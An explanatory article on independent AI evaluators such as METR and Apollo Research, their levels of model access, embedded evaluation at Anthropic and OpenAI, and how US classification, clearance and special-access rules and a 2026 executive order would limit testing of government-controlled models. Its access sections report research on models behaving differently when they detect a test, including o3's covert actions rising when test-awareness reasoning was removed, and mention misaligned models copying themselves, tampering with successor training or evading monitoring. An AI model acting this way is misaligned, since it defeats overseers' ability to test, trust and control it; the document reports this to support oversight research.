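# Outside evaluators and classified AI models: clearances, compartments and public reporting

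## What outside evaluators do, and what classifying a model would change

Outside evaluators are people and organisations that test AI models and are independent of both the company that built them and any government that controls them. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable of their time. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that a model might deceive the people who run it. Developers use the findings when they decide whether and how to release a model. Evaluators also publish much of what they find, which gives governments and the public some evidence that does not come from the developer alone.

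Nearly all of this work depends on the developer's consent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means in practice. If a government took control of a model, it would take over the power to consent. If it also classified the model, an evaluator who saw or repeated information without authorization could face criminal penalties.

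There is no public evidence that a state owns any leading Western AI developer, so much of what follows is conditional. But government institutes already test private models before release, and in June 2026 the United States created a classified testing programme under Executive Order 14409.

### Who the evaluators are

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR studies AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its older research measured what agents can do, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Most of its funding comes from donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable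 Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in deception by AI models. At its first anniversary, it described its subject as "deceptively aligned" systems, which appear to share their developers' aims but do not (Apollo Research, 2024). By December 2024 it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute. That year it was still looking for philanthropists who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

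SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, covers biological risks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour such as manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. University researchers work on testing methods as well as tests. Stephen Casper of MIT, for example, wrote the Charnock paper with four others. Commercial firms also evaluate models, and some take the developer's money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better.

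### Kinds of access

What an evaluator can find out depends heavily on how much access the developer gives it. At the lowest level, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, the evaluator types prompts into a finished model and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator see everything, including the gradients, which show how changes inside the model would alter its output. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it further).

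Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate matters from access to the model itself. An evaluator may know almost nothing about the training data, the company's own test results and the safeguards, or may know a great deal. Time ranges from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK institute each had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. From these ingredients the authors build three access levels:

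- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for releases that bring a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for step-changes in capability or for cases where the decision to deploy hangs on the result.

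The shortage of access affects government evaluators as well as nonprofits. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation alongside METR and Apollo among the testers that lack the time and model access for rigorous work.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, shows most clearly why the deeper kinds of access matter. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers often show outsiders only a summary of it or nothing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment the organisation ran with OpenAI on the model o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 considered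 that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The effect is sizeable, though the results come from one model and one family of tests, and researchers could not have measured it just by sending prompts and reading replies.

Even the raw chain of thought does not always show that a model suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model voiced such awareness in 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore asks for access to activations as well, and to versions of a model in which the developer has reduced the model's sense of being tested. Its general rule is that outside testers should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer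 can show that they do not need it.

Evaluators can learn things from internal documents that no experiment on a model can show, such as which safeguards the company runs and how it reached its conclusions. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The amount of access varies a good deal between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

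### Evaluators inside the company

Since the autumn of 2026, a few evaluators have had access closer to that of a developer's own staff. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access", which means letting them use internal tools and systems much as staff do. He committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of the others. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets a third party look at the material and report evidence and reasoned conclusions.

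EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require redactions within categories of sensitive information fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. The company aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

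Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits where the evaluators sit and what they can see, but it is much weaker on authority. An examiner acts for a regulator that the bank cannot send away, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, before the terms were public, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. The objection still applies under the October terms, which protect what METR may publish while it is inside. EconoTimes reports nothing in them that would oblige Anthropic to keep METR there.

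Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), dated 29 September, contains the fullest case for embedding. Until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model saved shortly before public release. Apollo finds three things wrong with that:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is still using the model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, set up unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor.
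- Much depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs and what staff do when it raises an alarm.
- Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a late test hard to interpret.

Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its argument about procedures is still strong, because evaluators can't find out by prompting a finished model whether anyone reads the monitoring logs.

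OpenAI followed on 16 November with a narrower version. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses model internals, as partners. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research plans for six of its staff to spend four months inside OpenAI examining training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits on what they may see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with a handful of models and states that this is not employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the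 pilot as much more restrictive than the promise.

Under Transluce's terms, its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about it. A model that a government built and kept secret would always be internal-only.

### The vocabulary of secrecy

Companies already guard their models with measures like a government's. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, accounts limited to the files a person's role requires, on-site reading rooms, escorts and personnel screening. All of these rest on contract, and the company can waive any of them when it wants an outsider to see more. State secrecy works differently, and readers need only four terms to follow it.

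Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret, so that only authorised people may lawfully receive it. A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to receive such information up to a stated level. The holder of the information must also decide that the cleared person needs it for an official task, a condition known as need-to-know. Some information is held in a compartment, a subdivision open only to people whom the government has individually approved for it, whatever their clearance.

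A company that holds classified information cannot decide on its own to give an evaluator access to it. Anthropic could choose to give METR desks and laptops, but if the government had classified the material on those laptops, each of the six evaluators would have needed a clearance and a need-to-know, and the government would have made the final decision on both.

Classification need not cover everything about a model. A government might classify the weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), only the results of certain tests, or the records of what officials used the model for. How much access outside evaluators lose depends on which of these it classifies.

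### Three degrees of state control

"State control" can take several forms. In the mildest, a company owns its model and sells it openly, while a government reviews it, perhaps with secret tests. A government can also run its own copy of a commercial model on a classified network, a computer system for secret information that has no ordinary connection to the internet. In the strongest form, a state-owned developer builds models that are secret from the start.

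The table shows what an evaluator without a clearance could still lawfully do in each case. The entries follow from the definitions above and assume the developer is willing.

| Kind of access | Government reviews a private model | Copy on a classified network | State-owned developer, secret models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a finished model | Yes | Commercial version only | No |
| Raw chain of thought | Yes | Commercial version only | No |
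| Internal documents | Yes, except classified passages | Those about the commercial version | No |
| Model internals | Yes | Commercial version only, if its weights stay unclassified | No |
| Employee-like access | Yes, outside classified rooms and systems | Unclassified parts of the company only | No |

Government review leaves the evaluators' present work almost intact, but they can no longer see the government's tests and results, and so can't check them. Outsiders who hold clearances can also be useful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has suggested that third-party assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or the expertise. A company that builds chatbots has no secret files on weapons design to check its model's answers against. A cleared outsider can bring that knowledge to an unclassified model, which is much easier to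 arrange than giving an uncleared outsider access to a classified one.

If a copy of a model were on a classified network, METR or Apollo could still test its commercial twin at every level of access that the company offered. But the results might not fully carry over, because the government might have fine-tuned its copy on secret data, removed some of its refusals or connected it to tools that the public version lacks. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made the related point that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the harness, the software around it, and that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Apollo's point about procedures applies even more strongly here, since who monitors the copy and what they do when it misbehaves would be details of a secret installation. Evaluators could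 learn a fair amount about the underlying model's abilities by testing the twin, but rather little about how safely the government was using its copy.

If a state-owned developer kept its models secret, uncleared evaluators would lose all five kinds of access, even the ability to type in a question, because the model's answers could themselves be classified. They would have only what the government chose to declassify and any open models the developer released. The secrecy would cause this loss, not the state ownership. If a state owned a developer but sold its models to anyone, outsiders would work much as they do now, except that officials instead of executives would decide whom to let in.

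## The rules an outside evaluator would have to satisfy

In the United States, a presidential order defines what the government may classify, and other orders and guidelines determine who may see it. A federal regulation covers the organisations that employ those people, and individual agencies add conditions for their most closely held programmes. An evaluator would have to satisfy all of these rules, in roughly that order.

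### When the government may classify a model

The main text is *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama issued that December. It was still in force on 17 August 2026, when the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) published appeal procedures under it. No later order appears to have changed the sections that matter for evaluators. Of the order's three classification levels, Confidential corresponds to damage to national security, Secret to serious damage, and Top Secret to exceptionally grave damage.

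Section 1.1 sets four conditions, and all of them must hold before the government can classify anything:

- An official with written authority to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into at least one of eight categories.
- The official finds that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

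The categories are broad and include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. A model that can break into well-defended networks, or give useful help with a pathogen, would probably fit at least one of them. The condition about ownership and control is therefore the main protection private models have from classification.

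The order does not define control, so this condition is easiest to apply in extreme cases. If a state-owned developer built a model, the government would own it and could classify it. If officials only tested a company's model before release, they could classify their own results but would have no obvious basis for classifying the company's weights. A copy on a classified network is a harder case, because the company may still own the underlying model while the government controls the copy. If officials have fine-tuned that copy on secret data, the new weights may contain classified information.

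Developers that already hold classified contracts must also follow 32 CFR Part 117, the federal regulation on how contractors handle classified information. Under the July 2026 text in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a contractor that creates something outside a classified contract and thinks it may need classifying must protect the material and ask the interested agency to decide. The regulation lists two conditions for classifying such material. One is that it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. The other is that the government at least partly owns it, controls it or had it produced. No "and" or "or" joins the conditions, so it is unclear whether both must hold. If both must, a company that trained a model without any classified information would have a good argument that the model can't be classified, even if the government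 had gained some control over it.

Officials might still be able to classify a model trained only on public text. Section 1.7 of the order lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal an association that they do not reveal separately, and that association meets the usual conditions for classification. A trained model is arguably such a compilation, although the drafters in 2009 were presumably thinking of documents.

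Section 1.7 also sets the main limits on classification. Officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law, to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. They may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. A general finding about how models learn to deceive would probably count as basic research, while a measurement of how well one model attacks power grids would not. The rule about embarrassment may help evaluators less than it appears to, because it depends on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove. If an agency's model evaded monitoring, the agency could classify the incident on the grounds that it revealed a vulnerability, and that might well be the real reason.

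Outsiders also have difficulty enforcing these limits. Under the order, officials should leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, but nobody has a right under the order to take that question to court. People who already have lawful access may challenge a classification, and a contractor that gets no answer from the agency within 120 days may appeal to an interagency panel. Someone without access can instead request a declassification review and, according to ISOO, can go to the panel if the agency has made no initial decision after a year. Developers often replace a frontier model in less than a year.

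What people write about a classified model can also be classified. Anyone who restates or summarises classified information, or generates it in a new form, must carry its markings forward, which is called derivative classification. In 2017, the last year with government-wide totals, officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify, and people applying existing decisions made 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. An evaluator's transcripts, scores and notes could therefore become classified without any official considering each one.

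The same article points out that executive orders govern almost the whole system. A president could therefore rewrite the conditions above, for AI models or anything else, without asking Congress. The order can't go beyond the president's powers, but it wouldn't prevent a successor from defining "control" broadly.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information is the main exception, because Congress regulates it directly through the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material used in them, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to classify it first, and the government does not have to own it.

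The Restricted Data rules could cover a private model that the executive order could not. Suppose an evaluator at METR prompted a commercial model for help with a warhead and received a correct, unpublished design. The transcript might be Restricted Data even though no official had ever handled the model. The contractor regulation refers to separate Energy Department rules that allow the department to classify privately generated Restricted Data. It also requires people with access to Restricted Data to submit anything that might qualify for review, even if it comes from open literature. Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date.

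The government's power to enforce this against someone who has never held a clearance is less certain. In 1979 it obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. No appeals court ruled on the question. In practice, the nuclear rules probably affect particular prompts and answers far more than whole models, since a model's weights also contain much that is unrelated to weapons.

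### Clearing the person

If a model is lawfully classified, an evaluator's staff have to qualify to see it. Section 4.1 of Executive Order 13526 requires each person to have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information.

Individuals cannot apply for a security clearance themselves. A contractor may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and only if access to classified information is essential to a classified contract. Under the eCFR text, contractors also may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. METR, for example, could not put twenty researchers through the process in case a classified model needed testing later.

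An applicant gives fingerprints, proves their citizenship and completes the SF 86, a long questionnaire about their life. Investigators do the same level of check for Confidential and Secret, and a more demanding one for Top Secret and SCI. Some agencies add a polygraph. The security agency may grant temporary eligibility in the meantime, but not to non-citizens.

An official then compares the results with the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016. They cover, among other things, allegiance, foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. The official considers the person's life as a whole and resolves any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

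Two of these guidelines could cause particular trouble for evaluators. The one on foreign influence covers close ties to people or organisations abroad, which are common among AI researchers. The one on outside activities covers work that could conflict with a person's security duties. One of its examples is service to an organisation that publishes material on defence or protected technology, which is close to an evaluator's ordinary job. The official may still decide that the work creates no conflict, but an evaluator should expect questions about it.

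Citizenship is a firmer obstacle. In 1994 Congress told the president to set binding procedures for access to classified information, in a provision now in the U.S. Code as *Procedures* (2014). President Bill Clinton issued them in August 1995 as Executive Order 12968, which restricts clearances to US citizens. Foreign researchers cannot hold one, even if they are permanent residents.

Non-citizens can sometimes receive a Limited Access Authorization instead of a clearance. The contractor regulation allows this only if the person has unique or unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no suitable US citizen is readily available. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), explains the process for defence contractors. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and covers one programme or project,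 and DCSA cancels it when the work ends. Before applying, the employer needs either an export licence or an official's written decision that the information may go to a foreign citizen. The applicant then undergoes the investigation normally used for Top Secret.

The authorization also excludes intelligence information, Restricted Data, cryptographic security material and anything that the United States is not allowed to release to the person's own country. A leading expert on model internals might well meet the test of unusual skill, but still could not get access under this authorization if the government classified the model as Top Secret.

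An evaluator who is found eligible must then sign a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness before getting access. The agreement is with the US government, so neither the developer nor the evaluator's employer can waive it.

Need-to-know is the hardest requirement for outside evaluators to meet. Under the order, a person must need the information for a "lawful and authorized governmental function". Informing the public about a dangerous model is not obviously a governmental function. An agency would need to make the evaluation part of its own work, for example by asking the evaluator for advice on whether to deploy the model.

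There are a few ways around the normal requirements, though none suits an evaluator very well:

- Agencies may waive need-to-know for historical researchers and for certain former officials. The waiver does not extend to scientists who study current systems.
- In an emergency, an agency head may disclose secrets to someone who is otherwise ineligible, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. An agency that had lost control of a model could use this to bring in outside experts, but it could hardly use it for routine tests.
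- The Department of Homeland Security may clear certain private-sector and other non-federal partners so that it can share cybersecurity secrets with them, and it takes on much of the security administration itself.

The Homeland Security arrangement is the most promising precedent because it brings in outsiders to share information with them rather than to have them deliver a product. However, it covers critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and the government would have to extend it considerably to cover a group that tests models for deception.

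### Clearing the organisation

An evaluator that works as an organisation rather than as individual consultants also needs a facility clearance. Despite the name, this is chiefly a finding about the organisation and the people who run it. Neither the organisation nor its employees may see classified information under a contract until the responsible security agency makes that finding. DCSA handles the process for defence work.

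eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out the conditions. An organisation cannot apply on its own behalf. A government contracting office must sponsor it, or a contractor that already has a clearance may do so, and the organisation must need access in order to take part in a contract or agreement. The reason for barring self-sponsorship is that the government grants access to meet its own needs, so somebody with such a need has to make the request. It also means that no evaluator, however competent, can start the process alone.

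A cleared developer could sponsor the evaluator. For instance, if Anthropic held a classified contract and a facility clearance, it could sponsor METR for part of the work. A developer's invitation is enough to let evaluators in today, but for classified work the security agency would also have to find a legitimate government need and decide that access was consistent with national security.

The organisation must also exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of detecting insider threats must all hold clearances, and the last two must be US citizens and employees of the organisation. These requirements could force a small research group to change its leadership. A group with a Canadian director, for example, could fail to qualify even if all the researchers it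 hired were American.

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is a separate test. A US organisation is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to direct or decide matters in a way that could lead to unauthorised access or harm the organisation's classified work. The organisation completes a form about its foreign ties, and the agency considers the extent and source of the influence, the sensitivity of the secrets, and the record of the foreign government concerned. Under the government-wide rule, also in eCFR, the agency must treat an organisation under FOCI as ineligible until suitable safeguards are in place.

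METR might face questions about FOCI even without a foreign owner, because DCSA would want to know about its British and EU funding. A finding of FOCI seems far from certain, since this funding does not prove that a foreign government can direct METR's decisions, and Britain is a close US ally. The regulation's possible remedies include changing contracts with foreign interests and reducing foreign income, so METR might have to give up some of the funding that now helps keep it independent of AI companies.

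Where a foreign interest owns shares, the remedies affect how the organisation runs itself:

- A board resolution may be enough for a small holding that carries no right to a board seat.
- A security control agreement suits an owner that has a seat but not effective control, and requires at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director.
- A special security agreement lets a controlling foreign owner keep a minority voice on the board. For Top Secret, SCI, SAP and certain other material, the government generally has to decide as well that access serves the national interest.
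- A voting trust or proxy agreement hands the foreign owner's votes to cleared US citizens, who then run the organisation almost independently of it. It places no special limit on what the organisation may see.

Foreign-ownership reviews may soon apply to evaluators that never handle classified information. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending the reviews to unclassified contracts and subcontracts, with a $5 million threshold. Pillsbury cites an estimate that the change would affect more than 37,000 entities, nearly 20 times as many as before.

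An organisation with a facility clearance can keep classified information on its premises only if the security agency separately approves its safeguards. Classified work on a computer requires an approved system that keeps unauthorised people out and protects the information from alteration. SCI requires a specially accredited room, called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), and SAPs have their own accredited facilities. These requirements matter more for AI evaluation than for policy advice, because an evaluator who studies activations needs large amounts of computing power and its own software, and both would have to be inside the secure system. A small organisation would find it much easier to work in rooms that the government or the developer already runs.

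There are two lighter arrangements. An agency can sponsor an organisation for a limited clearance, which covers a single, narrowly defined contract or circumstance. The sponsor must describe a compelling need and formally accept the risk. Alternatively, a cleared developer could hire individual experts as consultants. The regulation treats a consultant as the hiring contractor's employee for security purposes and allows access only on that contractor's premises or during authorised visits. A self-employed expert might then not need a facility clearance, but would be working for the developer, which outside evaluation is supposed to avoid.

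### Compartments and special access programs

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence information held in compartments, under rules that the Director of National Intelligence sets. It is not a level above Top Secret. Approval covers one compartment at a time, so an evaluator approved for one may not have access to another. If an intelligence agency fine-tuned a model on intercepted communications, evaluators would probably need approval for the compartments the data came from.

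A special access program (SAP) restricts access to a particular class of secrets more tightly than their classification level normally requires. Under Executive Order 13526, only the attorney general, the Director of National Intelligence, the secretaries of state, defense, energy and homeland security, and their principal deputies may create one without special authority from the president. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules are not enough to protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review the program every year.

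That last requirement conflicts with broad outside testing. The authority in charge of each program decides who goes on its access list. Candidates may face extra vetting, such as a polygraph test or a new review of their foreign contacts, and they sign a further agreement. An official who thinks three government testers are enough can turn away a fourth person with a perfect record just to keep the list short. The contractor regulation leaves the detailed terms to each contract, and a contractor must accept the security measures before it can negotiate about joining.

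The Defense Department sorts SAPs by how much it reveals about them. It admits that an acknowledged SAP exists but keeps the details secret. It hides the existence of an unacknowledged SAP from people without access. The executive order also lets agencies refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when that fact is classified. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged one that the secretary of defense has exempted from some normal reporting to Congress.

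Under 10 U.S.C. 119, the secretary of defense reports to the congressional defense committees every year and must normally notify them of a new special access program (SAP) 30 days before it starts. The secretary can waive the requirement to include certain information, case by case, after deciding that including it would harm national security. The information then goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. A handful of legislators would therefore know about a model in a waived SAP. They could ask whether anyone independent had tested it, but they could lawfully discuss the answer with few people.

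An evaluator with a federal contract might also find it harder to approach Congress. In *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*, Wakeman (2026) reported in November on a presidential order that lets agencies suspend or debar companies that do not comply. An evaluator that took the most likely route to a facility clearance would become a contractor and could then be subject to the order.

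### Two evaluators ask to test the same model

Suppose the Defense Department controls a frontier model and holds it at the Top Secret level in an acknowledged SAP. A non-profit in California and an evaluator in London both ask to test it. Both do excellent work, but neither the organizations nor their staff have any clearance. The table shows where the rules would stop each of them.

| Requirement | California non-profit | London evaluator | Who could let it through |
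|---|---|---|---|
| A sponsor | Stopped until someone with a government need requests its help | Stopped for the same reason | A defence contracting office, or a cleared contractor on the program |
| A cleared organisation | Eligible if its leaders qualify and its foreign ties are acceptable | Ineligible for a US clearance, as a foreign body located abroad | DCSA; for a British clearance, the British government |
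| Cleared people | Open to US citizens; closed to other staff at Top Secret | The same rule, which probably excludes most of its staff | DCSA |
| A place to work | None of its own, but it could use an existing secure site | The same | The agency that accredits the site |
| Need-to-know and a place on the access list | Stopped unless the program wants its help | Stopped unless the program wants its help and may share the secrets with Britain | The SAP's access authority; for Britain, also a US disclosure official |

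The California non-profit has a clear way to gain access to the model, but other people control every step. An official in the program would have to want the non-profit's help and write a contract that required it. DCSA would then examine the organisation and its staff, and the program would give a few of them access. Perhaps four of the non-profit's ten best researchers would be foreign citizens, who could not have access. They could design general tests, but their colleagues could not show them the results.

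The London evaluator would have to restructure or rely on its own government. It could set up an American subsidiary, but because the subsidiary would be under foreign control, it would need a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. It generally could not share premises with its parent. Cleared US citizens at the subsidiary could then test the model, but most of the evaluator's experts, who are in London, could not see the findings.

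Its other option is a British facility clearance. DCSA can verify a foreign company's clearance through government-to-government channels, usually when an American contractor wants to hire it as a subcontractor. Negotiations can't begin without an export authorization, and for a SAP the program would also have to agree to share its secrets with Britain. This is possible, since close allies do run secret projects together, but the two governments would be deciding about a relationship much larger than one evaluation.

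A lower classification would help a little. If the model were only Secret, a British expert working for a cleared US employer could seek a Limited Access Authorization. The regulation's list of exclusions does not mention SAPs by name, so the program's access authority could in principle admit that person if the information was releasable to Britain.

If the SAP were unacknowledged, neither evaluator would know there was anything to request. Someone inside would have to think of them and get permission to approach them. Whatever the type of program, neither evaluator could sue for access under the executive order, because it creates no right that a private party can enforce against the government.

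### How Britain and China differ

British vetting follows a similar pattern but treats nationality less rigidly. An employer or government body must sponsor the applicant, and companies that hold sensitive material on their own premises need a facility security clearance. The two main levels for secret work are Security Check and the much more intrusive Developed Vetting. Officials usually look for about five years' residence in the United Kingdom for the first and ten for the second. Foreign citizens can be cleared, although some posts and information are open only to British nationals. A London evaluator with an international staff might therefore be able to have more of its people work on a secret British model than the California group could have work on an American one.

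China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the legislature revised in 2024, defines state secrets by their bearing on national security and interests, includes secrets of science and technology, and does not generally require that the government own or control the information. The authorities could therefore more easily treat a private company's model as a state secret. Organisations need official approval for secret work, and the implementing regulations have long required that the people who do it be Chinese nationals. Those people also face limits on foreign travel, and on new employment for a period after they leave. The 2024 revision extended protection to "work secrets", which are official information that falls short of a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked. A Chinese institute might still test a secret Chinese model under these rules, but a foreign evaluator would have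 almost no lawful way to do so.

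## The classified US testing programme created in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the government uses a classified test to sort private companies' AI models. This is the closest existing case to a classified frontier model, though a mild one, because the companies still own the models and sell them to the public.

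### What the order set up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a test and a review procedure. The Defense Department acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, which would include finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides which models reach the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The order doesn't define covered frontier models any further, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*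 (2026), so a developer can't tell from the public text whether its next model will qualify.

Only cyber ability counts towards the designation. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, even if it was very good at deceiving its operators or could help design a pathogen. The programme therefore leaves out much of what METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio look for.

The review procedure is a voluntary framework with three steps:

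1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
3. The developer then releases the model early to "trusted partners", which it selects together with the government. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

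The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model. The public may wait much longer, since the order sets no time limit for the third step.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 can be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This protects developers less than it might seem to, because the clause doesn't stop officials from using other laws, as they did ten days later.

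According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the programme's records, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June. Within ninety minutes, Anthropic suspended public access worldwide to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau relied on an export-control power it had never used to control access to an AI model. It first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its own new models to government-vetted partners.

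A company deciding in August whether to volunteer a model would have had these events in mind. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already described the order as formally voluntary but said it built significant machinery. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Still, a developer can lawfully decline. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss important models if major developers declined, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review period was too short to find the risks.

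### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. One official said that things being unclassified did not mean the White House was going to "broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

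Officials went over the framework with companies on 4 August. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended, and Fortune (2026) also named Microsoft. Semafor had listed Meta among the companies due for a briefing. These reports do not establish which companies have agreed to take part, and the government has released no list. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected on X to regulating the world's most important technology with secret, voluntary rules.

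Public information about the framework's contents comes mostly from unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. That sounds broader than the order's test of cyber ability, although Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the scope as proprietary models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. According to both reports, the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Mitchell reported that officials were considering including them. The exclusion is convenient for outside evaluators because they can study open models without anyone's permission.

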